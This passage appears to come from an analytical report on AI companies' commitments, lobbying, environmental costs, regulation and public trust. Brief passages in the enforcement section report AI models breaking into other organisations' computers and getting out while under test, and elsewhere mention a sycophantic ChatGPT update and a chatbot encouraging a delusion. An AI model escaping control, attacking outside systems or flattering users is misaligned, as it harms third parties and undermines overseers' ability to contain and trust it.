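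The court refused the government's request in October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines aren't exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the state had told xAI it was exempt but said the court didn't have to agree. xAI's reliance on the state is a fair excuse for the first turbines but a much less persuasive one for those it added in 2026, after the federal environmental agency had said such machines needed permits and the NAACP had warned that it would sue.

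xAI has agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It said this would take a year, according to Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*. The court has not yet decided on penalties, and most of any penalty would go to the US Treasury. The NAACP's members would gain cleaner air if they win, but not payment for the months they have already breathed the exhaust.

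In return, the area gets jobs and taxes. Mississippi's governor announced in January that xAI would invest more than $20 billion in Southaven and create hundreds of permanent jobs. If that means 500 jobs, the investment comes to $40 million per job, because most of the money buys chips made elsewhere. The state also exempted the company from several taxes. In Memphis, Justin Pearson, a state legislator who opposes the project, said that xAI's taxes add less than about 1% to the city's budget (NCRC's *South Memphis Residents Skeptical of Musk's xAI Economic Growth Claims*). Even 1% can pay for useful services, but the money doesn't mainly go to the people exposed to the pollution. ProPublica found that the local chamber of commerce, which has a five-person team for xAI, had sent residents a mailer with inaccurate information about the project.

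### Electricity bills and climate targets

People who live far from a data centre can also pay for it. A utility that builds power plants and lines for one large customer normally recovers the cost from all its customers over decades. If the data centre closes or its contract ends after 15 years, households may have to pay off the rest. In Louisiana, where Meta is building a huge data centre, the utility Entergy had promised that other customers wouldn't pay for the project's power supply. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Entergy officials have backed away from that promise.

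Electricity prices can also rise because data centres compete for scarce power. In PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from Illinois to New Jersey, utilities pay power plants to be available at times of high demand. The grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that cost for the year starting June 2025 to existing and forecast data centres. That is about $140 a person, though businesses pay part of it. Where a grid has spare capacity, however, new demand can help limit price rises. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that from 2019 to 2024, states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed costs.

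Microsoft and Anthropic both promised in early 2026 to cover the costs that their data centres would otherwise add to household bills. Outsiders can check whether a company paid for a new power line, but it is much harder to check whether it covered a general rise in electricity prices, because that requires estimating what prices would have been without the data centres.

The climate promises are older and more precise. Google aims to halve its 2019 emissions by 2030, but reported that they had risen by 51% by 2024. From that level, it would have to cut emissions by two-thirds in six years to reach its target. Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but four years later its emissions were 23% higher. Neither deadline has passed, and both companies have bought a great deal of clean power. Both admit that their emissions rose partly because of the growth of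 data centres, including the steel and concrete used to build them. They chose not to slow construction, which would have kept them on course.

### Penalty or cost of business?

One way to compare these payments is to ask how long each company needs to take in the same amount of revenue:

| Payment | Amount | Time to take in that revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, pirated books | $1.5 billion | 14 weeks in the third quarter of 2025, 8 days a year later |
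| Facebook, American moderators | $52 million | 5 hours in 2020 |
| xAI, one violation lasting a year | Up to $45 million | 13 hours of SpaceX's recent AI revenue |
| xAI, 27 violations lasting a year | Up to $1.2 billion | 15 days of the same revenue |

The xAI figures are possible maximums, based on the limit of $124,426 a day for each violation. The second figure assumes that a judge would count each of the 27 original turbines separately, which is far from certain.

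A payment deters a company only if it is larger than what the company gained. The book settlement looks severe by that test, because Anthropic could have bought seven million books at $20 each for $140 million, less than a tenth of what it agreed to pay. But the delay made the settlement easier to afford. Anthropic downloaded most of the pirated books in 2021 and 2022, when it was a start-up, and agreed to pay in 2025, when it was worth more than $180 billion. A new company that expects to grow as fast might still take the risk, particularly if it thinks it will fail without the books.

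The turbines are a clearer case. The energy-data firm Cleanview, cited by Gaffney, estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. The first 27 turbines could supply at least 495 megawatts, worth about $5 billion to $6 billion a year. A $45 million penalty would be less than 1% of that, so a company that expected it would still have good reason to start early. Even a $1.2 billion penalty might not change the decision, but an order to switch off the turbines probably would, because it would stop the revenue.

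## Lobbying, election money and the laws that result

Legislators decide how large a fine can be and what a judge can order, and AI companies try to influence those decisions. Lobbying is legal and often useful, since few legislators have experience training AI models. It conflicts with a company's commitments when the company privately asks for weaker rules than it publicly supports, or hides its role in the lobbying.

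### How companies influence the law

Companies have five main methods:

- **Direct lobbying.** Staff or hired lobbyists meet officials and comment on drafts. American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, but not what they say in meetings.
- **Election spending.** A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a company whose owners are hard to identify.
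- **Funding advocacy groups.** A parents' group or research institute may persuade people who would distrust the company itself.
- **Drafting bills.** Legislators' offices have few specialists, so a finished text is welcome, and its definitions often survive into later versions.
- **Legal pressure.** A subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, can cost a small group of critics time and money even if a court later narrows it.

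### OpenAI and Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2022 lawmakers considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk too. That September OpenAI privately argued against this, according to documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission and reported on in June 2023. OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but that customers might use it in high-risk ways.

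The final Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't classify general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. It sets separate duties for their developers, which are strictest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction as OpenAI, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

While OpenAI was seeking these changes, Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The same month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because someone can want licences for the most dangerous models without wanting every chatbot regulated like a medical device. OpenAI also said that European policymakers had asked for its comments.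 But the public learned their contents only nine months later, too late for anyone outside the process to respond.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down and hire an outside auditor every year. Fortune (2024) noted that the bill would have added legal duties to the companies' voluntary pledges to the White House. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive companies out of California.

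Some of the industry's objections improved the bill. GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”* quoted a critic who pointed out that the shutdown rule seemed to assume developers could control versions of their models that other people had modified. Developers can't switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, so legislators limited the rule to copies the developer controls.

Another amendment, which Anthropic had sought, largely removed the attorney general's power to seek penalties for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that the state didn't yet know enough to prescribe precautions and should punish bad outcomes instead. That is a serious argument for ordinary accidents but a weak one for catastrophes, because a company may be unable to pay for the damage. After the amendments, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its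 costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway, objecting that it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits that September, AI News reported in *Anthropic backs California’s AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*. Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

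In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic warned that without such a law, companies could face growing incentives to weaken their safety programmes. When the law was about to take effect, Anthropic said companies would no longer be able to abandon their commitments quietly. Two months later, Anthropic openly gave up its own promise to pause, which SB 53 didn't prevent.

The evidence on AI regulation mostly contradicts the common accusation that large companies support rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals for federal rules, published in June 2026, would revive this accusation. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had expected it to protect them from competition. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in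 annual revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would likewise cover only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

The accusation is partly right for companies just above such a revenue threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has also warned that safeguards could burden small companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His concern is sound if a law's threshold is based only on computing power, since a small developer could cross it as chips get cheaper. A revenue threshold largely addresses this concern.

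### Overriding the states

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set minimum rules and let states add stricter ones, or it can forbid stricter ones. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve companies of state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, without setting federal safety rules instead. Anthropic opposed the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

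President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law, so by June 2026 he was urging Congress to override them. Anthropic responded that Congress should not do so unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state laws but require licensed outside evaluators. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another bill, the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, according to sources in Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026).

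The companies' main argument for a single national law is that conflicting state rules are expensive. Reporting the same incident to fifty offices on fifty forms would waste a developer's money without making anyone safer. So far the problem seems modest. Anthropic uses one compliance document for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and states can copy each other. OpenAI itself asked Massachusetts to consider a requirement similar to one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. (Anthropic supported the Massachusetts text that OpenAI objected to.) The cost would grow if many states passed very different laws, and a strong federal law would then be better. Banning state laws without passing a strong federal one would save companies money mainly by removing the protection that state laws provide.

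### What the election money bought

Two networks of super PACs carried this dispute into the November 2026 elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation and a national law that overrides the states | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in OpenAI, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit |
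| New York's 12th District primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Most of these figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. OpenAI takes in more than that in a day. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, to a network whose aims suit the company. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the non-profit could not be used in elections. Anthropic's money can still pay for the group's other work and leave more of its other donations for campaigns, which limits the condition's effect.

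Bores, a New York legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law. Leading the Future's backers wanted to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost in June, although his supporters had the larger budget. His loss is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. But legislators elsewhere who are considering similar bills now know that they could face $8 million in hostile advertising.

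After the primaries the networks avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest contests also lost. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of these Republicans might have lost regardless of their views on AI.

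Win rates are a poor measure of what such money achieves. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how the cryptocurrency industry's committees spread small sums across races their candidates were always going to win, which rewards allies and makes the committees look powerful. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. The sitting members it helped may be grateful, regardless of what voters think. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

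Some of the money is hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). No regulator is known to have ruled on the complaint.

### OpenAI's subpoenas and its children's coalition

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups, several of which had criticised its plan to change its legal form. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer there, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena demanding, among other things, his private messages about the bill. The head of another group, the Midas Project, said it had trouble buying insurance afterwards.

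OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics. That was a fair question, and Encode answered that he wasn't. But possible ties to Musk don't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a California safety bill, which had little to do with his claims. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI admits sending the subpoenas, but the allegation that it meant to intimidate its critics is unproven.

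A few months later, OpenAI had trouble with groups it wanted as allies. After Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children from chatbots, Common Sense Media proposed putting similar rules to California's voters. OpenAI proposed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two announced a compromise measure. Several advocacy groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability. The sponsors put it on hold and turned to the legislature instead, and the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition was to support their effort there.

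OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition and, as of April, was its only funder. The San Francisco Standard reported that month that some children's groups had endorsed the coalition's priorities, or considered doing so, without knowing how far OpenAI was involved. At least two withdrew when they found out. OpenAI had publicly announced its work with Common Sense Media, so anyone following the issue could have known about its role, and the newspaper called the priorities fairly uncontroversial. Common Sense Media was also still willing to criticise ChatGPT's protections for teenagers that October. But groups deciding whether to lend their names should know who is paying, and the coalition could easily have told them in its e-mails.

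### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had set out its public position four months earlier, so anyone can compare the two:

| Subject | Public framework, June | Leaked draft, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State laws | No override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 |
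| Outside evaluators | Governments and industry should set standards for them | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Dangerous models | Government can "block or deter" their deployment | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that the danger is foreseeable and imminent |

Other details weakened the draft further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators could take payment from the company they were checking, as long as it didn't depend on the result. Because evaluators would have no licence to lose, they could win customers by being lenient. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that a judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it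 in use. The draft would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape their developers' control.

Anthropic's explanation has changed. It first said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in its public framework (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). Within days its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in legislative form, and he promised to revise the part on state laws. On 7 December Amodei said that Anthropic's position had never changed, that he hadn't read the text, that his staff had gone beyond their task and that the language on state laws was too broad.

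Cimino defended the court procedure as a protection against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some disasters can't be undone. He is right about catastrophic dangers, since a mistaken order costs a company some weeks of sales. But Anthropic had reason to fear abuse, because a federal court had found that the government unlawfully retaliated against it.

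That fear can't explain why the draft set no standards for evaluators. Hashim and Mowshowitz think Anthropic put its business interests first. Careless drafting is also possible, and no internal message about the motive has become public. Either way, Anthropic admits that it privately asked Congress for a broader override of state law than it publicly supported.

### What binds the companies now

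| | Main duties | Who enforces them | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
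| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Nobody | None |

The European Commission's powers are the strongest. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine general-purpose models itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale in the EU. At recent revenue rates, the largest fine would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $2 billion for Anthropic. A sales restriction could cost them far more, since it would last until they complied.

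The Commission hasn't yet fined anyone under these powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was examining how models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations within weeks.

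Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the models were being tested when they got out. The Commission could argue that an attack on someone else's computer is no longer just a test. If it loses that argument, its powers will begin only when a company releases a model, which would have been too late to help Hugging Face.

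Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it creates no legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A voluntary agreement can still be useful because governments can conclude one in months and companies can begin sharing alerts before any parliament votes. But Google and Meta were free to decline this one, whereas they must comply with the AI Act if they offer their models in Europe.

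## How broken commitments become public distrust

A voluntary agreement such as the Paris Call reassures only people who believe the companies will keep it. To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to them because one expects them to behave well. A person who describes an illness to ChatGPT trusts OpenAI in this sense, since they can't see what the company does with the conversation.

In a 1995 paper that most later research builds on, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that people look for three qualities in whoever they are asked to trust: the skill to do the job (ability), a wish to do them good apart from any profit (benevolence), and adherence to principles they find acceptable (integrity). Someone can rate a company high on one quality and low on another. For example, a user may think OpenAI's engineers are brilliant but doubt that the company would delay a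 launch for the user's sake. A conflict between profit and a promise raises doubts about benevolence and integrity, which a better model does not remove.

### Why a broken promise does more damage than a mistake

Able people sometimes fail, so one failure is weak evidence that someone lacks ability. Honest people seldom cheat, so one act of cheating is strong evidence of dishonesty. Suppose the public thinks a company is 60% likely to be sincere and 60% likely to be capable, and expects lapses at the invented rates below. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives these results:

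| Lapse | How often a good company has one | How often a bad company has one | Belief after a lapse | Belief if there is no lapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken promise | 10% | 50% | 23% | 73% |
| Technical failure | 30% | 50% | 47% | 68% |

One broken promise lowers the public's belief in the company's sincerity by 37 points, while one kept promise raises it by only 13. After breaking one, the company would have to keep three in a row to get back above 60%.

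Experiments support this reasoning. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a video of a job interview with an accountant who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her last job. Some viewers were told that she allegedly hadn't known the rules, and others that she had allegedly filed it incorrectly on purpose to please a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules. When the accusation was about her honesty, a denial worked better, because an apology confirmed that she had cheated.

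In a 2006 experiment, Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues tested whether selfish behaviour damages trust more when it also breaks a promise. About 260 people played a money game over several rounds. A player could pass money to a partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to return. At first the partner returned nothing. A later run of fair behaviour restored the player's trust unless the partner had also lied about what they would do. In that case trust never fully recovered, even if the partner also apologised and made a new promise. The stakes were small and the players were strangers, so the experiment is better evidence that broken promises do lasting damage to trust than of how much damage they would do among a chatbot's users.

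Evidence also comes from employees, who depend on a company's promises for years. Hao Zhao and colleagues combined 51 studies in 2007 and found a strong correlation, about 0.65, between believing that an employer had broken its promises and mistrusting it. Part of this correlation probably arises because people who already distrust an employer are quicker to notice a broken promise.

Openly admitting a failing seems to limit the damage. Jillian Jordan and colleagues found in 2017 that people judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied about their own conduct, because condemning a vice is a more convincing way to appear virtuous than lying about having it. Hypocrites who admitted to the vice escaped most of the blame. If this applies to companies, Anthropic lost less trust by openly dropping its promise to pause than it would have by leaving the promise in place and ignoring it. If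 California proves its claim that OpenAI gave false assurances about its tests, the damage would be greater.

### From a promise to disbelief

Anthropic's promise to pause shows how distrust can build. The promise raised expectations because many people thought it was binding. When the company replaced it, critics could infer a commercial motive. *The MisAnthropic Statement* cites the weakened pledges as one more reason to doubt the company.

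Critics then become more suspicious of later assurances. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, called the idea so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. Gyges argued mainly from the evaluators' weaknesses, so the earlier retreat may have had little influence on that judgment. These critics all follow AI companies closely. Most people have probably never read a safety framework and are more likely to form their opinion from news about sexual images or a chatbot that encouraged a delusion.

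### How one company's conduct affects the others

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated in a 2019 working paper that the scandal cost BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart about 105,000 sales in the United States, worth $5.2 billion. Some buyers left Volkswagen for those brands, but more avoided German cars altogether.

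AI products may be even more prone to this. In two experiments with about 1,400 people in total, Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues described an assistant that behaved immorally. In the first, people thought worse of the whole group the assistant belonged to, whether it was a chatbot or a human. In the second, the researchers gave the assistant a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. The effect persisted for AI but disappeared for humans, perhaps because people see AI systems as much alike. The experiments concerned assistants rather than the companies that make them. But few customers can compare two companies' safety measures, so they might naturally judge all the companies by the worst.

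Spillover is therefore another externality, because a company that breaks a promise keeps whatever it gained but shares the loss of reputation with its competitors. A careful company has some reason to expose a careless one, as Anthropic did with its commercials about advertising, but doing so may also remind people that they distrust chatbots.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language to win trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge of ethics washing prominent in 2019, after serving on the expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. He said that the group had planned to list uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but that members close to industry got these "red lines" softened.

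Calling an ethical pledge a sham requires evidence that the company's conduct didn't change. Google withdrew from a Pentagon competition partly because of its 2018 pledge on weapons, so that pledge doesn't qualify. Google later dropped the pledge, which is a reason to doubt its next one but doesn't prove that the first was a sham.

Ethics washing harms companies that mean what they promise. If sincere and insincere companies all publish the same principles, publishing them is no evidence of sincerity, so sensible readers ignore them. In the example above, the public's belief would stay at 60% no matter how well the principles were written.

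The same suspicion now extends to warnings about AI. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes commentators who think that companies talk about human extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms or to get small rivals banned. He replies that independent experts share the fear and that several company leaders expressed it before they had companies. In a 2024 survey he cites of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence that any particular policy is proposed in good faith, since someone who honestly fears a technology can still write rules for it that suit their own business.

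Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, thinks Anthropic would do better to talk less about safety. She argues that airlines learned a company does more harm by naming a fear about itself than by keeping quiet. That may be sound marketing, but flying had become safe while airlines were learning to keep quiet about it. An AI company that took her advice would be hiding a danger it believes is real.

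### What people tell pollsters

Polls often mix up trust in AI systems, in the companies that make them and in the governments that regulate them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February, keeps the last two apart. It asked how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" and in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center (2026) also published the answers from August 2024, when it had used the same wording:

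| Confidence | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Some | 24% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Not too much or none | 59% | 59% | 62% | 67% |

Confidence in companies was low but did not fall. Between the two surveys, Google dropped its pledge on weapons, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and removed the caps on its investors' returns, and Grok posted millions of sexualised images. If such decisions regularly turned the public against AI companies, confidence should have fallen. Perhaps the people who noticed were already distrustful. Good experiences with chatbots may also have made up for bad news. The second survey came before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so it doesn't measure any effect of that event. In December, Pew's *Key finding* (Ludwig,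 2026) reported that only a small share of Americans trust the heads of technology companies to serve the public, but that finding covers the whole technology industry.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. That question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it is a poor measure of opinion about OpenAI or Anthropic. The public relations firm Edelman, which asks about AI companies more directly, reported in 2024 that trust in them had fallen in five years from 61% to 53% worldwide and from 50% to 35% in the United States. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, when few people could have named an AI company, so the starting figures may not be very meaningful.

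Trust in AI itself varies widely between countries. In an Edelman poll published in November 2025, 87% of people in China said they trusted it, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States.

### Other explanations for the same figures

Fear of losing work could produce much of this distrust even if companies kept every commitment in their safety frameworks. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is growing among young adults, who worry that AI will take jobs.

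Many people also distrust institutions in general. Pew's figures for the government are worse than those for companies, and they partly depend on who is in power. According to The Next Web (2026), a Pew survey in March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. General distrust probably doesn't fully explain companies' low scores, though. In Gallup's 2025 survey of institutions, about a quarter of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, roughly three times Pew's share for companies and AI. The two questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

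Differences between companies are better evidence that conduct matters, because fear for jobs and distrust of institutions should lower trust in all of them. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's interest. Facebook came last, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it. Three months earlier, newspapers had revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook may already have been less popular than the others, so the survey doesn't prove that the scandal reduced confidence in it.

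Researchers could test whether broken commitments cause public distrust by giving some people a true account of a company that revised a safety promise, giving others an account of the same company without the revision, and asking both groups how far they trust the company, its rivals and its next promise. Without such studies of real AI companies, the evidence comes mainly from research on other industries and from laboratory games. The claim is plausible, but the Pew trend is a reason to doubt that the effect on the general public has been large so far.

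### Why people use what they don't trust

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young Americans are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Yet 58% of US adults under 30 had tried ChatGPT by early 2025, compared with 34% of all US adults.

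People can use an AI product without much trust in the company that makes it. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet relies on the model's ability and can check the result, so the company's integrity hardly matters. Many people use AI because an employer or a teacher expects it. Others worry about harm to society, which they can't prevent by giving up a chatbot on their own. Leaving one company in protest is pointless if its competitors seem no better. Rising use is therefore poor evidence that the public has forgiven the companies, although OpenAI treats people's return to ChatGPT as a sign that the product is useful.

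Some distrust is useful. A patient who checks a chatbot's advice with a doctor is safer, and voters who doubt companies' voluntary promises are more likely to demand laws. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that societies should aim to trust only those who deserve it, rather than to increase trust overall.

Distrust does harm when people stop distinguishing careful companies from careless ones. If a company expects nobody to believe its promises, being careful won't win it customers, so it loses a commercial reason to keep an expensive promise. Blanket distrust could also obstruct a slowdown that many people want. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that most people agree the industry needs oversight, but few really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. A pause would need both groups because they know the models best, but outsiders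 may suspect that any plan they propose is meant to hold back a competitor.

### Apologies, penalties and outside checks

In the experiment with the accountant, people forgave mistakes more easily than dishonesty, which gives companies a reason to describe deliberate choices as mistakes. OpenAI called its launch of the flattering update "the wrong call". Anthropic said that staff had gone beyond their task when they drafted its bill for Congress. Both accounts may be true, but a company hiding a deliberate choice would have reason to say the same.

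Disclosure helps because it gives outsiders evidence other than the company's word. It works best when the company can't choose what to reveal. Comparisons between companies may also encourage disclosure. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies at first showed little or no interest in the survey for the institute's safety index, but that more than half took part in 2026.

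A penalty makes a promise more believable because it would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. In the earlier example, the public thinks a company is 60% likely to be sincere. If every sincere company would agree to pay a large automatic fine for breaking its promise, but only three in ten insincere ones would, that likelihood would rise to 83% for a company that agreed. The promises to pause in the old safety frameworks carried no fine. Companies also gain more trust when they volunteer for penalties. In experiments with Japanese participants, Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe found in 2005 that an organisation regained trust after a scandal by offering to accept monitoring and penalties, but not when it was forced to accept the same terms.

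### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic has volunteered for an unusual amount of outside checking. It is giving staff of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, access similar to an employee's, as *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October. Six of them have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Neely (2026) notes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*.

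*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, that it had no right to disclose what it found, and that nobody should call the work an audit. By early 2026 the terms were better. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies could remove any non-public information about themselves or withdraw altogether, but METR sent them the draft as a notice and didn't ask for approval.

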